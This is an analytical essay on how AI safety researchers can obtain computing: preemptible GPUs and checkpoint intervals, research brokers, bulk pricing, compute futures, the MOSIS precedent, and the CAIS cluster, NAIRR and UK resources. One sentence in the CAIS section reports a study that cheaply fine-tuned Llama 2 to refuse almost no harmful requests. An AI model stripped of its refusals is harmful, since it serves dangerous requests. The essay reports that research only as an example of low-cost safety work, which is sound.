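A provider that lends idle chips will usually want the right to take them back. Jobs run on these terms are called preemptible, meaning the provider may stop them at short notice. Cloud firms sell this kind of capacity under names like "spot", and the large public clouds typically give the customer between 30 seconds and two minutes of warning.

Without precautions, a training run that stops after 19 hours has to start again from the beginning. Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of everything the run needs to continue. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them, and a record of how far the run has got through the data. For a model with eight billion weights, this comes to roughly 100 gigabytes, so saving it in two minutes requires storage that writes about 0.8 gigabytes a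 second. That storage must remain available after the run loses its machine.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work at each interruption. Let s be the time to save, M the mean time between interruptions and t the time between saves. Saving takes up a share s/t of the run. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves and so destroys t/2 of work. Since this happens once every M, the share of time lost is t/2M. The total cost is:

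s/t + t/2M

A larger t makes the first term smaller and the second one larger. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives a simple rule for the best interval:

t = √(2 × s × M)

If saving a checkpoint takes 2 minutes and interruptions come every 6 hours, or 360 minutes, the best interval between saves is √1,440, or about 38 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then each add about 5 percent to the run time, or roughly 10 percent in total. Each restart adds more time, because the researcher's software has to find the new machine, load the checkpoint and get the chips working again.

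| Mean time between interruptions | Best time between saves | Saving and lost work | Added by restarts of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 76 minutes | 5% | 0.7% |
| 6 hours | 38 minutes | 10% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 26% | 17% |

Interruptible chips are worth using if they are more than about 12 percent cheaper than reliable ones, assuming one interruption every 6 hours. With one interruption an hour, the discount would have to be around 30 percent. These figures leave out the time spent waiting for chips to become free again, which uses no GPU-hours but can turn a two-day run into a two-week one.

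A longer warning can prevent most of the lost time. If the provider gives five minutes' notice and saving takes two, the job can save after the warning arrives and lose almost no work. It then needs regular checkpoints only to protect against breakdowns, which are rare on a single server. One extra save every 6 hours takes up about half a percent of the run, compared with the 10 percent lost when interruptions are unannounced. Giving a few more minutes of notice would be a very small burden for most providers, so a broker should ask for that before it asks for more chips.

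Interruptions become much worse as a job uses more servers. Suppose each provider takes back a given server once every six days on average, independently of the others. A job on one server can run for days without interruption. A job that needs 24 servers at once will lose one every 6 hours on average, and the other 23 must stop until that server is replaced. Dedicated clusters have a similar problem with breakdowns, as in the Llama 3 run that failed about once every three hours, but their operators can keep spare machines in the same building. A broker using other people's idle chips may have no spare with a fast enough link to the rest of the job's servers.

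### Research that can wait, and research that cannot

Many small, independent jobs are the safest work to run on surplus chips. The hypothetical study of 30 fine-tuning runs is close to ideal because if a provider takes back one server, only one run stops. Researchers can also train dozens of small models with deliberate flaws this way, or repeat an experiment with different settings.

Running an open model over a fixed set of texts is easier still. The software only has to record which texts it has finished, so an interruption loses just the work on the few in progress. This category includes much of interpretability, such as recording a model's internal activity over a billion tokens, as well as many evaluations that consist of separate questions and the use of a model to write training examples for another model.

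Long tasks with AI agents are harder to resume after an interruption. An agent that has worked on a programming problem for six hours has changed files, started programs and perhaps sent requests to other machines. To resume fairly, the evaluator must save all of that along with the conversation. Otherwise the agent has to start over. If long attempts are the most likely to be interrupted, dropping unfinished ones would bias the results towards tasks the agent completes quickly. Training by trial and error is similarly hard to resume because one part of the system generates attempts while another updates the weights, and both must restart from the same point.

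Surplus capacity is a poor choice for work that has a deadline or needs uninterrupted access. An evaluator with one week to test a model before its release can't spend three days in a queue. A researcher can't run an experiment with human volunteers if the model may become unavailable halfway through a session. Debugging also goes badly on preemptible machines, because the researcher has to watch the job and try things out. A few reliable chips are better for debugging, even if the full experiment later runs on surplus.

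Large pretraining runs are the least suited to surplus capacity, because they need hundreds or thousands of linked chips for weeks. Price reports from late November are consistent with this. On 28 November, Musk wrote that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters cost more, in some cases significantly more. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported the remark, along with his claim that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. He was selling GPU capacity during a week of bad news about prices, so the claim about the average deserves some doubt. The difference between the two types of cluster is more believable, because the reported price cuts were for small clusters. SpaceX had lowered its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what its biggest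 customers pay.

A deployment Musk calls small is very large by the standards of outside research. One with 5,000 chips has more than 60 times as many as the CAIS cluster. Nearly all the experiments safety researchers now run would fit in the part of the market where, by this account, prices are falling. The exception is large controlled comparisons of pretrained models.

A researcher who needs a private model can use spare capacity only if it belongs to the company that owns the model. AI companies need enough machines for their busiest hours, so some machines are free at night or between launches. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold answers at half price to customers willing to wait up to a day, which lets them fill quiet periods. A safety group with 10,000 test questions loses little by waiting until morning. A company could give researchers this surplus more easily than raw chips, since it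 would not have to let outsiders into its machines.

### When demand returns

The main objection to relying on surplus capacity is that it disappears when paying customers return, and the spring of 2026 supports this. SemiAnalysis reports that customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. By March, renting an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time was nearly impossible. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 Hopper chips, half had sold out completely. Interruptible chips became expensive too. Customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s that it could take back at any time, more than three times the Blackwell price that Tunguz reported that spring.

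Evaluators may find the least surplus in the weeks when they have a new model to test. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 prices, which could mean that releases use up spare chips. The correlation is loose, though, and changes in supply also move prices. Pooling surplus from several providers would not help much, because a surge in demand affects all of them at once.

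Forecasts for 2027 disagree. The Cailianshe report quotes a Goldman Sachs trading head who thinks oversupply is the biggest medium-term risk, and Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, who expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. Clarke is not a neutral source, because Dell sells servers. Spending data from Ramp, which manages business expenses, are no clearer. Ramp customers' spending on AI tokens rose 42 percent in July and less than 2 percent in October, but in the week to 15 November it was 12 percent higher than a month earlier. New US export rules may also release more chips. A broker therefore needs terms that work in both a glut and a shortage.

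A broker could ask a provider for a reserved minimum, such as 50 chips at all times, plus any free chips up to a total of 500. At $5 per chip-hour, the guaranteed 50 would be worth $2.2 million a year, a tenth of the value of the full 500. The broker would keep urgent evaluations, debugging and shared storage on the reserved chips and queue everything else for the surplus. If the provider's demand rose again, researchers would wait longer, but their work would not stop. The provider has a reason to prefer this to a fixed donation of, say, 200 chips, because it gives up less when chips are scarce. The broker could also buy the minimum and ask for only the surplus as a gift.

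A notice period protects larger jobs. The *Liberty Times* found in Anthropic's prospectus that the first fixed terms of some of its SpaceX contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' written notice. Ninety days is ample time to finish almost any experiment on 64 chips and copy the results elsewhere, but it is too short to guarantee the 12-month allocations that the NAIRR Pilot gives. A broker with such a contract should therefore promise researchers no more than three months at a time. Providers may well refuse to give a charity the same notice as a customer that pays billions, but even a week's notice would allow most of the runs described here to finish.

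The most durable arrangement is for owners to donate older chips outright, so that they can't take them back when rents rise. Older chips are adequate for much of this research, which often uses small open models, though newer models may increasingly need the memory of newer chips. The broker does take on the running costs. Under the same assumptions as before, five hundred H200s would need about 750 kilowatts of power and cooling, which many university buildings could not supply, and staff to replace parts as they fail. It might be easier for the donor to transfer ownership but agree to house the chips where they are for a fixed number of years.

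However, owners can now sell their used chips instead of donating them. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a resale market for used H100 and A100 chips, as SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported. A broker with money can also buy used chips there without waiting for a donor.

Many holders of surplus also have no right to donate the hardware. Anthropic only rents the H200s, so it could at most pass on the time left on its lease, if the contract allows that. Neoclouds own their chips but often borrow against them, and their lenders are unlikely to let them give away the collateral. A broker should therefore ask AI startups for idle weeks on the clusters they rent, and ask for donated machines only from companies that own their chips debt-free.

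## What does a broker add to simply giving researchers money?

A broker has to offer researchers something worth more than the freedom they would have with cash. A funder could instead give them money and let them rent their own chips. They could then choose whichever provider suits the experiment, switch halfway through, or hire a programmer if they need one more than chips.

Giving researchers money works badly when providers won't rent computing in small amounts. Most rentals in early 2026 ran for at least six months. At $15.25 per chip-hour, roughly what SpaceX reportedly charged small renters of Blackwell chips in the autumn, six months on one eight-chip server would cost about $534,000. A group with $300,000 could not afford that lease, even if it needed the server for only a few weeks. *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a newsletter article, explains that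 providers are inflexible because firms such as CoreWeave borrow heavily to build large clusters, and build them only after a leading AI company commits for at least three years. By the time a cluster opens, almost no capacity is left for universities.

A broker could lease computing and divide it among a dozen groups. It might also get a lower price, replace many contracts with one, employ engineers for the groups to share, and vet researchers for the providers. The lower price is the easiest of these benefits to measure.

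### What the bulk discount was worth

SpaceX's small renters paid between $15 and $15.50 per Blackwell GPU-hour before November 2026, according to the SemiAnalysis note that the *Liberty Times* reported. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12. At the middle of each range, and with a broker that adds a 5 percent fee, a $300,000 grant would buy:

| How the group rents | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $300,000 |
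|---|---|---|
| Directly, as a small renter | $15.25 | 19,700 |
| Through a broker paying $11 plus 5% | $11.55 | 26,000 |

The extra 6,300 hours would pay for another fine-tuning study of 4,800 GPU-hours, with some left over.

However, a bulk customer usually commits to a block of hours and pays for all of them, used or not. Let P be the small renter's price, B the bulk price, f the broker's fee as a share of B, and u the share of the bought hours that researchers actually use. Each useful hour then costs B(1 + f)/u, and the broker is cheaper only if:

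u > B(1 + f)/P

With these prices, the threshold is 11.55/15.25, or about 76 percent. It falls to 68 percent with the widest gap in the reported ranges ($15.50 against $10) and rises to 84 percent with the narrowest ($15 against $12). Doubling the fee to 10 percent raises the threshold only to 79 percent. The formula assumes that a group renting for itself uses everything it pays for. If it uses only 90 percent, perhaps because someone left a server running over a weekend, the threshold drops to 68 percent.

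A 5 percent fee would support only a small staff. If an engineer and an administrator together cost $400,000 a year, the broker would have to buy $8 million of computing a year to pay them from the fee, or about 83 chips running continuously. A smaller broker would need a higher fee or a separate grant for its staff.

A research broker is also unlikely to get the $11 price. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX covered more than 220,000 chips, and a customer renting 83 is still small by comparison. The reports don't give the minimum order size for the discount, so 26,000 hours is the best case.

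### Keeping the chips busy

Whether a broker can use 76 percent of its hours depends on how many groups share them. Imagine 30 groups that each need an eight-chip server one day in five, at unrelated times. A group that leased its own server would leave it idle for 80 percent of the time. Together, the groups need six servers on an average day, but some days they need more:

| Servers the broker leases | Share of hours used | Days when every group gets a server at once |
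|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 76% |
| 8 | 75% | 87% |
| 9 | 67% | 94% |

The last column ignores any backlog from earlier days, so real waits would be somewhat longer. Only the seven-server lease beats the threshold, but someone would have to wait on about one day in four. Larger pools do much better. With 300 such groups and 70 servers, researchers would use 86 percent of the hours, and no group would have to wait on about 93 percent of days.

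Research groups' busy periods tend to overlap. Many groups submit papers to the same few conferences and need chips in the weeks before the deadlines, and evaluators all want to test a new model when it comes out. The broker can fill the quiet weeks with jobs that can wait, but researchers with cash can stop paying in those weeks if somebody will rent to them by the hour.

### When small renters were offered the bulk price

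After SpaceX's reported price cut in November, a small renter could also pay about $11 an hour, so the $300,000 grant would buy 27,300 hours directly. The broker would still deliver 26,000, about 1,300 fewer because of its fee. Its threshold would rise to 105 percent, which no broker can reach.

According to Cailianshe's report, small customers had paid more because chips were so hard to find. Parekh likewise concluded that this premium was gone. SemiAnalysis had still found rents rising only a few weeks before the note, so a discount of more than a quarter disappeared in less time than a new charity would need to hire its first engineer.

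A broker that had signed a long lease at $11 would be even worse off if prices kept falling. Once small renters could get chips for $9, groups with their own money would leave, and the broker would still have to pay for the unused hours. Buying in bulk moves the risk of falling prices from researchers to the broker, which may have fewer reserves than a university.

SpaceX may not be typical. Most of its leases are short and it expects a large delivery of new chips in 2027, so it has more reason than other providers to fill its older machines quickly. The discount may also remain for tightly connected clusters. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that Musk said in a post on X that these clusters were getting more expensive, and adds that capacity for 1,024 chips or more was insufficient even at a premium. Few outside researchers need that many chips,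 but those who want to compare large pretrained models do, and they might get a cluster by buying together when none of them could alone.

### Contracts, engineers and vetting

The other services do not depend on a provider's price list. If 30 groups each wanted the option of using five providers, they would need 150 contracts. With a broker, they would need 35, one for each group and one for each provider. Most groups would sign with only one or two providers, so the real reduction is smaller, but a group that has signed with the broker can move to another machine without signing another contract. Its university may still insist on its own review, as with the request that received an automated ticket after 18 days, but it would have one set of terms to review instead of five.

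An older proposal, the forum post *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, centres on shared engineers. It asked safety researchers whether they would want a computing cluster independent of any university. According to the post, research groups outside industry spend many hours managing small numbers of servers. Universities make this worse by purchasing slowly and limiting engineers' pay. An independent organization could pay more, and one engineer could set up software for dozens of groups. If each of 30 groups loses half a day a week to server problems, the total is equivalent to three full-time researchers. Even a good engineer would prevent only part of that loss, but preventing a small part would be enough to justify a salary.

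A broker's vetting saves work for both providers and donors. A provider that has never heard of a small safety group has no easy way to judge it, but it can get to know one broker over several years. In the replies to *Just Compute*, one reader objected that donors would rather fund their favourite research than a mixture. Another answered that most major donors lack the time or expertise to vet research and would prefer to leave it to someone else. *Just Compute* proposes letting donors earmark gifts for particular fields. This might raise more money but would undo some of the benefit of pooling, because chips reserved for one field stand idle when researchers in that field don't need them.

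A charity could do all of this without handing out computing. It could give cash grants, negotiate standard contracts and employ engineers who help with whatever machines the researchers rent. Researchers would keep most of the freedom that cash gives them, and this would be a sensible default whenever they can easily rent chips at a fair price.

### Proposals to buy chips for researchers

*Just Compute* went much further. It imagined a founder raising billions of dollars for computing, and argued that a charity's chip purchases would also slow down frontier companies, which are short of chips, by using up part of the supply. Such a slowdown is implausible. If a chip with its share of the server and network costs $40,000, a billion dollars buys 25,000 chips. Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the charity would remove about 0.15 percent of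 it, and chipmakers would respond to the extra demand by making more.

A reader made a better argument, that future GPU-hours might be underpriced. If AI systems learn to do valuable research, an hour on a chip will become worth much more. A charity would gain from this if it owned chips, but not if it held ordinary credits, because credits are fixed amounts of money.

Prices over the past year show how much timing matters. Someone who spent $300,000 on one-year H100 contracts at the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour got about 176,000 hours. The same money bought 128,000 hours in March 2026. But someone who fixed a price of $14.30 an hour for B300s in mid-October 2026 would have got 24 percent fewer hours than a buyer who waited until 24 November. A charity is no better than other buyers at predicting whether prices will rise or fall. Fixing a price in advance still helps a research group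 with a set plan, because the group then knows that the grant will pay for the whole experiment.

The proposal for a university-independent cluster was more modest and openly described its problems. Nobody had offered to run the cluster, demand was uncertain because some groups already had large university clusters, and decisions about access could become political.

Someone who replied to the post questioned whether researchers needed a cluster at all. Google was giving away time on its AI chips, TPUs, through its TPU Research Cloud programme, but recipients still had to pay for other cloud services, such as storage. The person said many could not find even $500 a month for these services, which would have given them access to TPU time worth more than $50,000 a month. They suggested setting up an organization inside Google's cloud to pay these bills for its members.

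On those figures, $300,000 would have supported 50 researchers for a year and given them access to about $30 million of TPU time at list prices. The value to them was lower, because researchers used to Nvidia chips often have to rewrite software for TPUs and would not have bought so much time themselves. Even so, the return was far better than a bulk discount could offer. These researchers needed a small amount of money quickly, for an expense their grants did not cover.

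The post's author was persuaded to put this ahead of a shared cluster but worried that Google could close the programme at any time. The reply was that researchers would be no worse off than before, and would have lost less than the price of one A100. That is true of researchers who can pause their work, but an evaluator who has promised a result by a certain date needs more dependable access.

### How commercial brokers and exchanges work

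Companies that need chips can already use commercial intermediaries. A broker asks how many chips the client wants, what type, how well connected they should be and for which months, then collects offers and negotiates. On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, owners list machines at their own prices and renters choose among them. The San Francisco Compute Company built something closer to an exchange, where customers could bid for a cluster for a fixed period and sell back hours they no longer wanted. Being able to resell hours would help a research broker a great deal, because it would have to use a smaller share of them itself.

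Private brokers mostly negotiate their commissions and do not publish them. One published rate is the 12 percent Amazon has charged sellers on its marketplace for unused server reservations. At that rate, the break-even threshold in the SpaceX example would be 81 percent. A charity should also find out who pays its broker, because a broker that earns a percentage of the lease from the provider makes more money if the charity signs for more chips and a longer term than it needs.

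These firms find chips for customers who can pay. They have no reason to judge whether a safety study is worthwhile, and a $20,000 rental may earn them too little to bother with.

### The plan for a market in computing

In July 2025, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* suggested that better markets might help researchers more directly. It observed that anyone seeking large-scale computing must often sign long-term contracts that most academics and many startups cannot afford. It recommended "improving the financial market for compute" and pointed to other commodities, which have spot markets, where people buy at today's price for immediate delivery, and forward markets, where they agree on a price today for later delivery.

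The plan did not explain how such a market would get chips to a university, which the newsletter article called a "black box". A neocloud demands a three-year commitment partly because its lenders want to know that the rent will come in. If it could use futures to fix that rent, its lenders might let it accept shorter leases and smaller customers, such as universities. This would need a futures market that reaches several years ahead. Silicon Data, a company that publishes chip rental prices, already estimates rents up to 36 months ahead, according to 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. An estimate is much less useful to a lender than a signed contract.

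Exchanges took up the idea quickly. Intercontinental Exchange and the index company Ornn announced computing futures on 19 May 2026, and Architect, a financial technology firm, announced an exchange for them nine days later (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, 2026). The exchange group CME planned to begin trading its own on 5 October, using Silicon Data's prices. *芝商所(CME.US)计划于10月5日推出算力期货 开辟对冲AI风险新途径* (金融界, 2026) describes two contracts, one equal to a month's rent of an H100 and the other to a month's rent of a B200.

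The launch then stalled. On 19 August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures exchanges, asked the public whether computing was suitable for such contracts. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time for October. According to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, CME's chief executive complained about the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that the regulator had received more than 100 responses and that exchanges were still seeking permission in mid-November.

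For example, suppose a broker expects to rent 50 B200s for one month next spring and buys 50 futures at $9 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so this fixes its rent at about $328,500. If the market price rises to $12, the chips will cost an extra $109,500, but the broker gains the same amount on its futures. If the price falls to $7, it loses $73,000 on the futures and saves that much in rent. The broker needs spare cash, because an exchange collects losses as they happen, months before the broker saves on rent.

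Futures would not get the broker any chips. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) expects most of these contracts to settle in cash at first, because delivering computing is difficult. In March 2026, renting a Hopper chip or a B200 was almost impossible, so a researcher with futures would have received money but struggled to find any chips to rent. Compute Desk, which raised $45 million in November, plans to spend part of it on technology for physical delivery. If that works, it would help researchers more than futures that pay only cash.

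The futures price may also differ from what a small renter pays. The CFTC's request describes a fragmented market in which most of the value is in private deals and prices vary widely by provider, region and type of contract. Ornn's B200 index fell by 88 cents an hour in November, while SpaceX's price for small Blackwell clusters fell by about $4. Futures tied to an index would have tracked the costs of renting those clusters very poorly.

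Some of the regulator's doubts concern the indices. Some indices use providers' advertised rates, so a large provider could move an index by changing its own price list. Computing also cannot be stored. When oil for later delivery is expensive, traders can buy oil today, store it and sell it later, which ties the price for later delivery to today's price. Traders can't do this with GPU-hours, and 杨 notes that the usual pricing theory therefore does not apply. Futures could still work, since electricity is also hard to store and has had futures for decades, but prices may swing more.

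Researchers could benefit from public prices even if they never trade. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, pointed out that two companies could pay very different prices for the same capacity without knowing whose was reasonable. With public prices, a group quoted $15.25 would at least have grounds to ask why. As well as markets, the action plan recommends partnerships with technology companies to give researchers more computing through the NAIRR Pilot, which is a broker.

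### The precedent of MOSIS

A similar research broker succeeded once before, in chip manufacturing. In the late 1970s, university groups could design chips but could rarely get them made. Factories produce chips on slices of silicon called wafers, using a set of patterned plates called masks. The masks were expensive, and commercial manufacturers had little interest in making a dozen chips for a professor.

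MOSIS, which began in 1981 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, put many groups' designs on the same wafer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it at first, and the NSF later helped pay for student work. Researchers sent in their design files over a network. MOSIS checked that the files followed the manufacturing rules, combined them into one layout, ordered the masks and wafers from commercial companies, and sent each group its finished chips some weeks later.

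If a set of masks and a batch of wafers cost $60,000 and 40 designs fit on each wafer, each group would pay $1,500 instead of the full amount. Factories also found the work easier, because they received a normal order from one experienced customer, MOSIS, which answered the 40 beginners' questions itself.

Factories did not want competitors to learn the details of their processes, so MOSIS also published simplified design rules that worked at several factories. A student could use these to design a chip without seeing any one factory's confidential data. Researchers who needed the detailed rules had to sign a confidentiality agreement first. MOSIS also put test structures on the wafers and measured them, which helped show whether the factory or the designer had caused a fault in a chip.

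Much of this carries over to computing. A broker can act as a single competent customer for providers, answer beginners' questions, and create a standard way to submit jobs to several providers' machines. It can also be the one to sign confidentiality agreements and see details that most researchers don't need. Government money mattered too, because it meant MOSIS did not have to rely on a 5 percent fee while it built up demand.

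A set of masks costs about the same whether it carries one design or 40, so sharing it saves money however the factory sets its prices. GPU-hours, however, have no such fixed cost. Forty experiments use 40 times as many hours as one, so pooling them saves money only if the provider chooses to give a discount. SpaceX's price cut made that discount worthless within weeks.

Chip factories also had less at stake than AI companies do. They sold manufacturing to outsiders and did not need the same wafers for their own products, whereas an AI company that lends chips or opens a model gives up something it could use itself. A factory could make a chip from a finished design file without further contact, but a researcher uses a cluster or a model for weeks and can change the experiment every day. A safety study may also well embarrass the company whose model it tests, while an academic chip was unlikely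 to embarrass the factory that made it.

The nearest equivalent of a shared wafer would be a shared training run. Training a pair of ten-billion-weight models for a controlled comparison takes about 16,600 GPU-hours on H100s, too much for most groups. If 50 groups studied the same pair, each group's share would be 332 GPU-hours. This saving would not depend on the price of a GPU-hour, but the groups would have to agree on which models to train, as MOSIS's users had to agree on a common manufacturing process.

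## How do public and charitable pools share out their computing?

An organisation that gives computing away must ration it by something other than price. It can choose among projects, limit the hours each one gets, or admit people freely and have them queue. Most charitable and public pools use all three methods to some extent. The CAIS cluster is worth examining closely because it serves only safety researchers and has detailed public rules.

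### The CAIS cluster

The Center for AI Safety launched the cluster in February 2023. It used to be more than three times as large. *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the charity's form for new users, describes 256 A100 chips, while *CAIS Compute Cluster*, the technical documentation, lists 80. The difference is about 1.5 million GPU-hours a year.

CAIS's cluster is probably now open to new outside applicants only if they hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The application form is closed to everyone, but CAIS invites these grantees to email on its main page about the cluster. Neither notice is dated and both still describe 256 chips, so a grantee should ask before counting on a place.

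Existing users can still propose new projects. CAIS limits how long an approved project can last, but not how many chips or GPU-hours it can use. Three times a year, in early February, June and October, CAIS asks lead researchers for an update, and those who do not send one lose their access. A new project can run for one or two of the four-month periods between updates. The updates are due just after the deadlines of three big machine learning conferences, when researchers should have results to show. Anyone who wants more time has to apply again, and CAIS then considers what the team has already produced on the cluster. Early-career researchers and people on training programmes usually get access to only some of the machines.

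Jobs may run for at most 48 hours unless the staff agree to more, which is enough for most safety research. The hypothetical study of 30 fine-tuning runs, each on eight chips for 20 hours, could run ten at a time and finish in 60 hours if nobody else were using the cluster. Pretraining a model with ten billion weights on 200 billion tokens would not be realistic without a special arrangement. The run would take about two weeks on all 80 A100s, each of which is about a third as fast as an H100. The team would have to save its progress and rejoin the queue six times, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips.

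By November 2023, about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects. Split evenly, its 256 chips would give each project about four, as many as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. But one project can use dozens of chips at once while the others need none.

A year later, around 350 researchers had used it and produced 109 papers, 77 of them in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). Even if all 256 chips had run continuously since the launch, the average would be about 39,000 GPU-hours per paper, enough for roughly eight fine-tuning studies. Some papers needed very little computing. One showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to train Meta's Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests.

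The number of papers does not show how many of them the cluster made possible. In a 2023 CAIS survey of its users, 70 percent of the labs that replied said they could not have done their project at its current scope without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped up their work significantly. But people who depend on a free service have reasons to praise it, and a survey of users leaves out researchers who never got in. Some of those researchers may have found chips elsewhere, which would suggest that the cluster mattered less than its users thought.

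### The National AI Research Resource

The NAIRR Pilot is much larger and covers all of AI research. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Its priorities include interpretability, security and trust, so a safety project has a fair chance. But it competes for the same machines with projects on identifying crop pests and planning cancer treatment, two of the examples in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

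The eligibility rules exclude many outside safety researchers. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*). Foreign citizens can join most projects, but a nonprofit in London cannot apply. Applicants also need an institutional email address, which rules out independent researchers who have only a personal account. Small safety organisations in the US are better placed because nonprofits and startups can apply as well as universities (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *NAIRR Program*).

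In September 2025, the government-funded machines open to NAIRR projects had about 1,360 H100s or closely related Grace Hopper chips. Vista in Texas had 608 of them and DeltaAI in Illinois had 456. NAIRR projects share these machines with other research programmes.

A programme's share of a machine can be much smaller than the machine's full capacity. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, put the combined capacity of the pilot's machines at roughly 5,000 H100s. It estimated that projects had been able to draw on about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which the machines together could have done in about ten days at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, that much machine time would have trained only one model of 100 billion weights on two trillion tokens. Most of the capacity was probably in Summit, a supercomputer that closed in late 2024, so the estimate is a poor guide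 to what is available now.

Companies and nonprofits have added computing and model access of their own. NSF lists what they promised during the pilot, including:

| Contributor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, with access to leading models |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours and staff support |
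| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| Amazon | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours for training a scientific model |

*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), by the neocloud Voltage Park, confirms that the company's chips are H100s. A million hours would cover about 200 of the 4,800-hour fine-tuning studies. OpenAI's pledge is the one most clearly meant for safety research, but it is small by current standards. At the $2,400 of computing a day that the median OpenAI researcher used, a million dollars would last one person 417 days.

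Researchers cannot always use what a company has pledged. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause", while Microsoft's was still open. A group that had designed its experiment around Nvidia's cloud would have had to wait or move to another machine. Some companies also offered what NAIRR calls deep partnerships, in which their staff collaborate on selected projects. Each partnership has its own deadlines and review.

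The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, aims to let researchers study the internal activity of very large models from their own computers, while the models run on shared NAIRR machines such as DeltaAI. One open model needs 13 H100s just to hold its weights. If dozens of groups can send their experiments to the same running copy, none of them needs 13 chips of its own. For research on open models, this may be a better use of scarce hardware than giving each group a separate allocation.

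### Bigger machines and more staff

The US government is now making NAIRR permanent. In September 2026, the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* lists the centre's duties, which include coordinating the providers, running the website where people find resources, and training and supporting users. The list does not include buying chips, so the centre is a broker of the agent kind, and others will still have to supply the computing.

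Some of the computing will come from new public machines. In 2025 the NSF chose Georgia Tech to build the $20 million Nexus. Its planned speed for AI work was about 400 × 10^15 operations a second, comparable to a few hundred H100s. Georgia Tech can keep up to a tenth of the capacity for its own researchers. Horizon, at the Texas centre, is much bigger and is designed to have about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Even if each were no faster than an H100, a tenth of them could pretrain the ten-billion-weight model in less than a day. Machines like Horizon could make large controlled comparisons practical for outside researchers, provided reviewers are willing to give one safety project hundreds of chips at once.

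The NSF also plans to spend $100 million on up to ten regional hubs. It will pay for coordination, technical staff and training, and each hub's partners will supply the computing. The partners may be universities, state governments, companies or charities. Technology companies usually donate chips or credits but not engineers, so public money for staff fills a gap. But a state with few rich universities or technology companies may struggle to find partners that can supply the chips.

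Support from ACCESS could also disappear, because the NSF award that pays for it ends in 2027. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, including many that NAIRR has not reached. The new operations centre is still working out how the permanent NAIRR will run. Allen and Taufer ask whether these programmes will reach researchers at institutions with fewer resources, and whether those researchers know how to use them.

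### Britain and the European Union

Safety researchers in Britain may soon be better supplied than those in the United States. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing over five years for safety research in the UK, to be delivered through British cloud companies. If it spreads this evenly, the pledge comes to $50 million a year. At the late-November price of $6.53 an hour for an H200, that would keep about 870 chips running constantly:

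$50 million ÷ ($6.53 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 870 chips

That is more than ten times as many chips as CAIS has, and each of them is also much faster. But a pledge in dollars does not guarantee a number of chips. The same money would cover about 525 chips at $10.87 an hour, Ornn's price for a B300 at the time, and fewer still if Nvidia's partners charged their advertised prices. A pledge in GPU-hours on a named chip would protect researchers from this.

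The headline figure also doesn't show who will choose the projects. Researchers might apply to a public body, the cloud companies or Nvidia itself, and each would probably favour different work. A cloud company knows which jobs will run well on its machines but is poorly placed to judge a safety proposal. Nvidia can judge technical quality but has interests of its own. Before planning around the pledge, a research group would need to know whether it guarantees access to chips at all times or only when there are spare ones, and whether it pays for storage and support.

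The core of Britain's public AI Research Resource is two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips, about four times as many H100-class chips as the NAIRR machines had that September. When the government announced the two machines, it promised its AI safety institute priority access. Other researchers apply through the public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, and share what remains with scientists from every field that uses AI.

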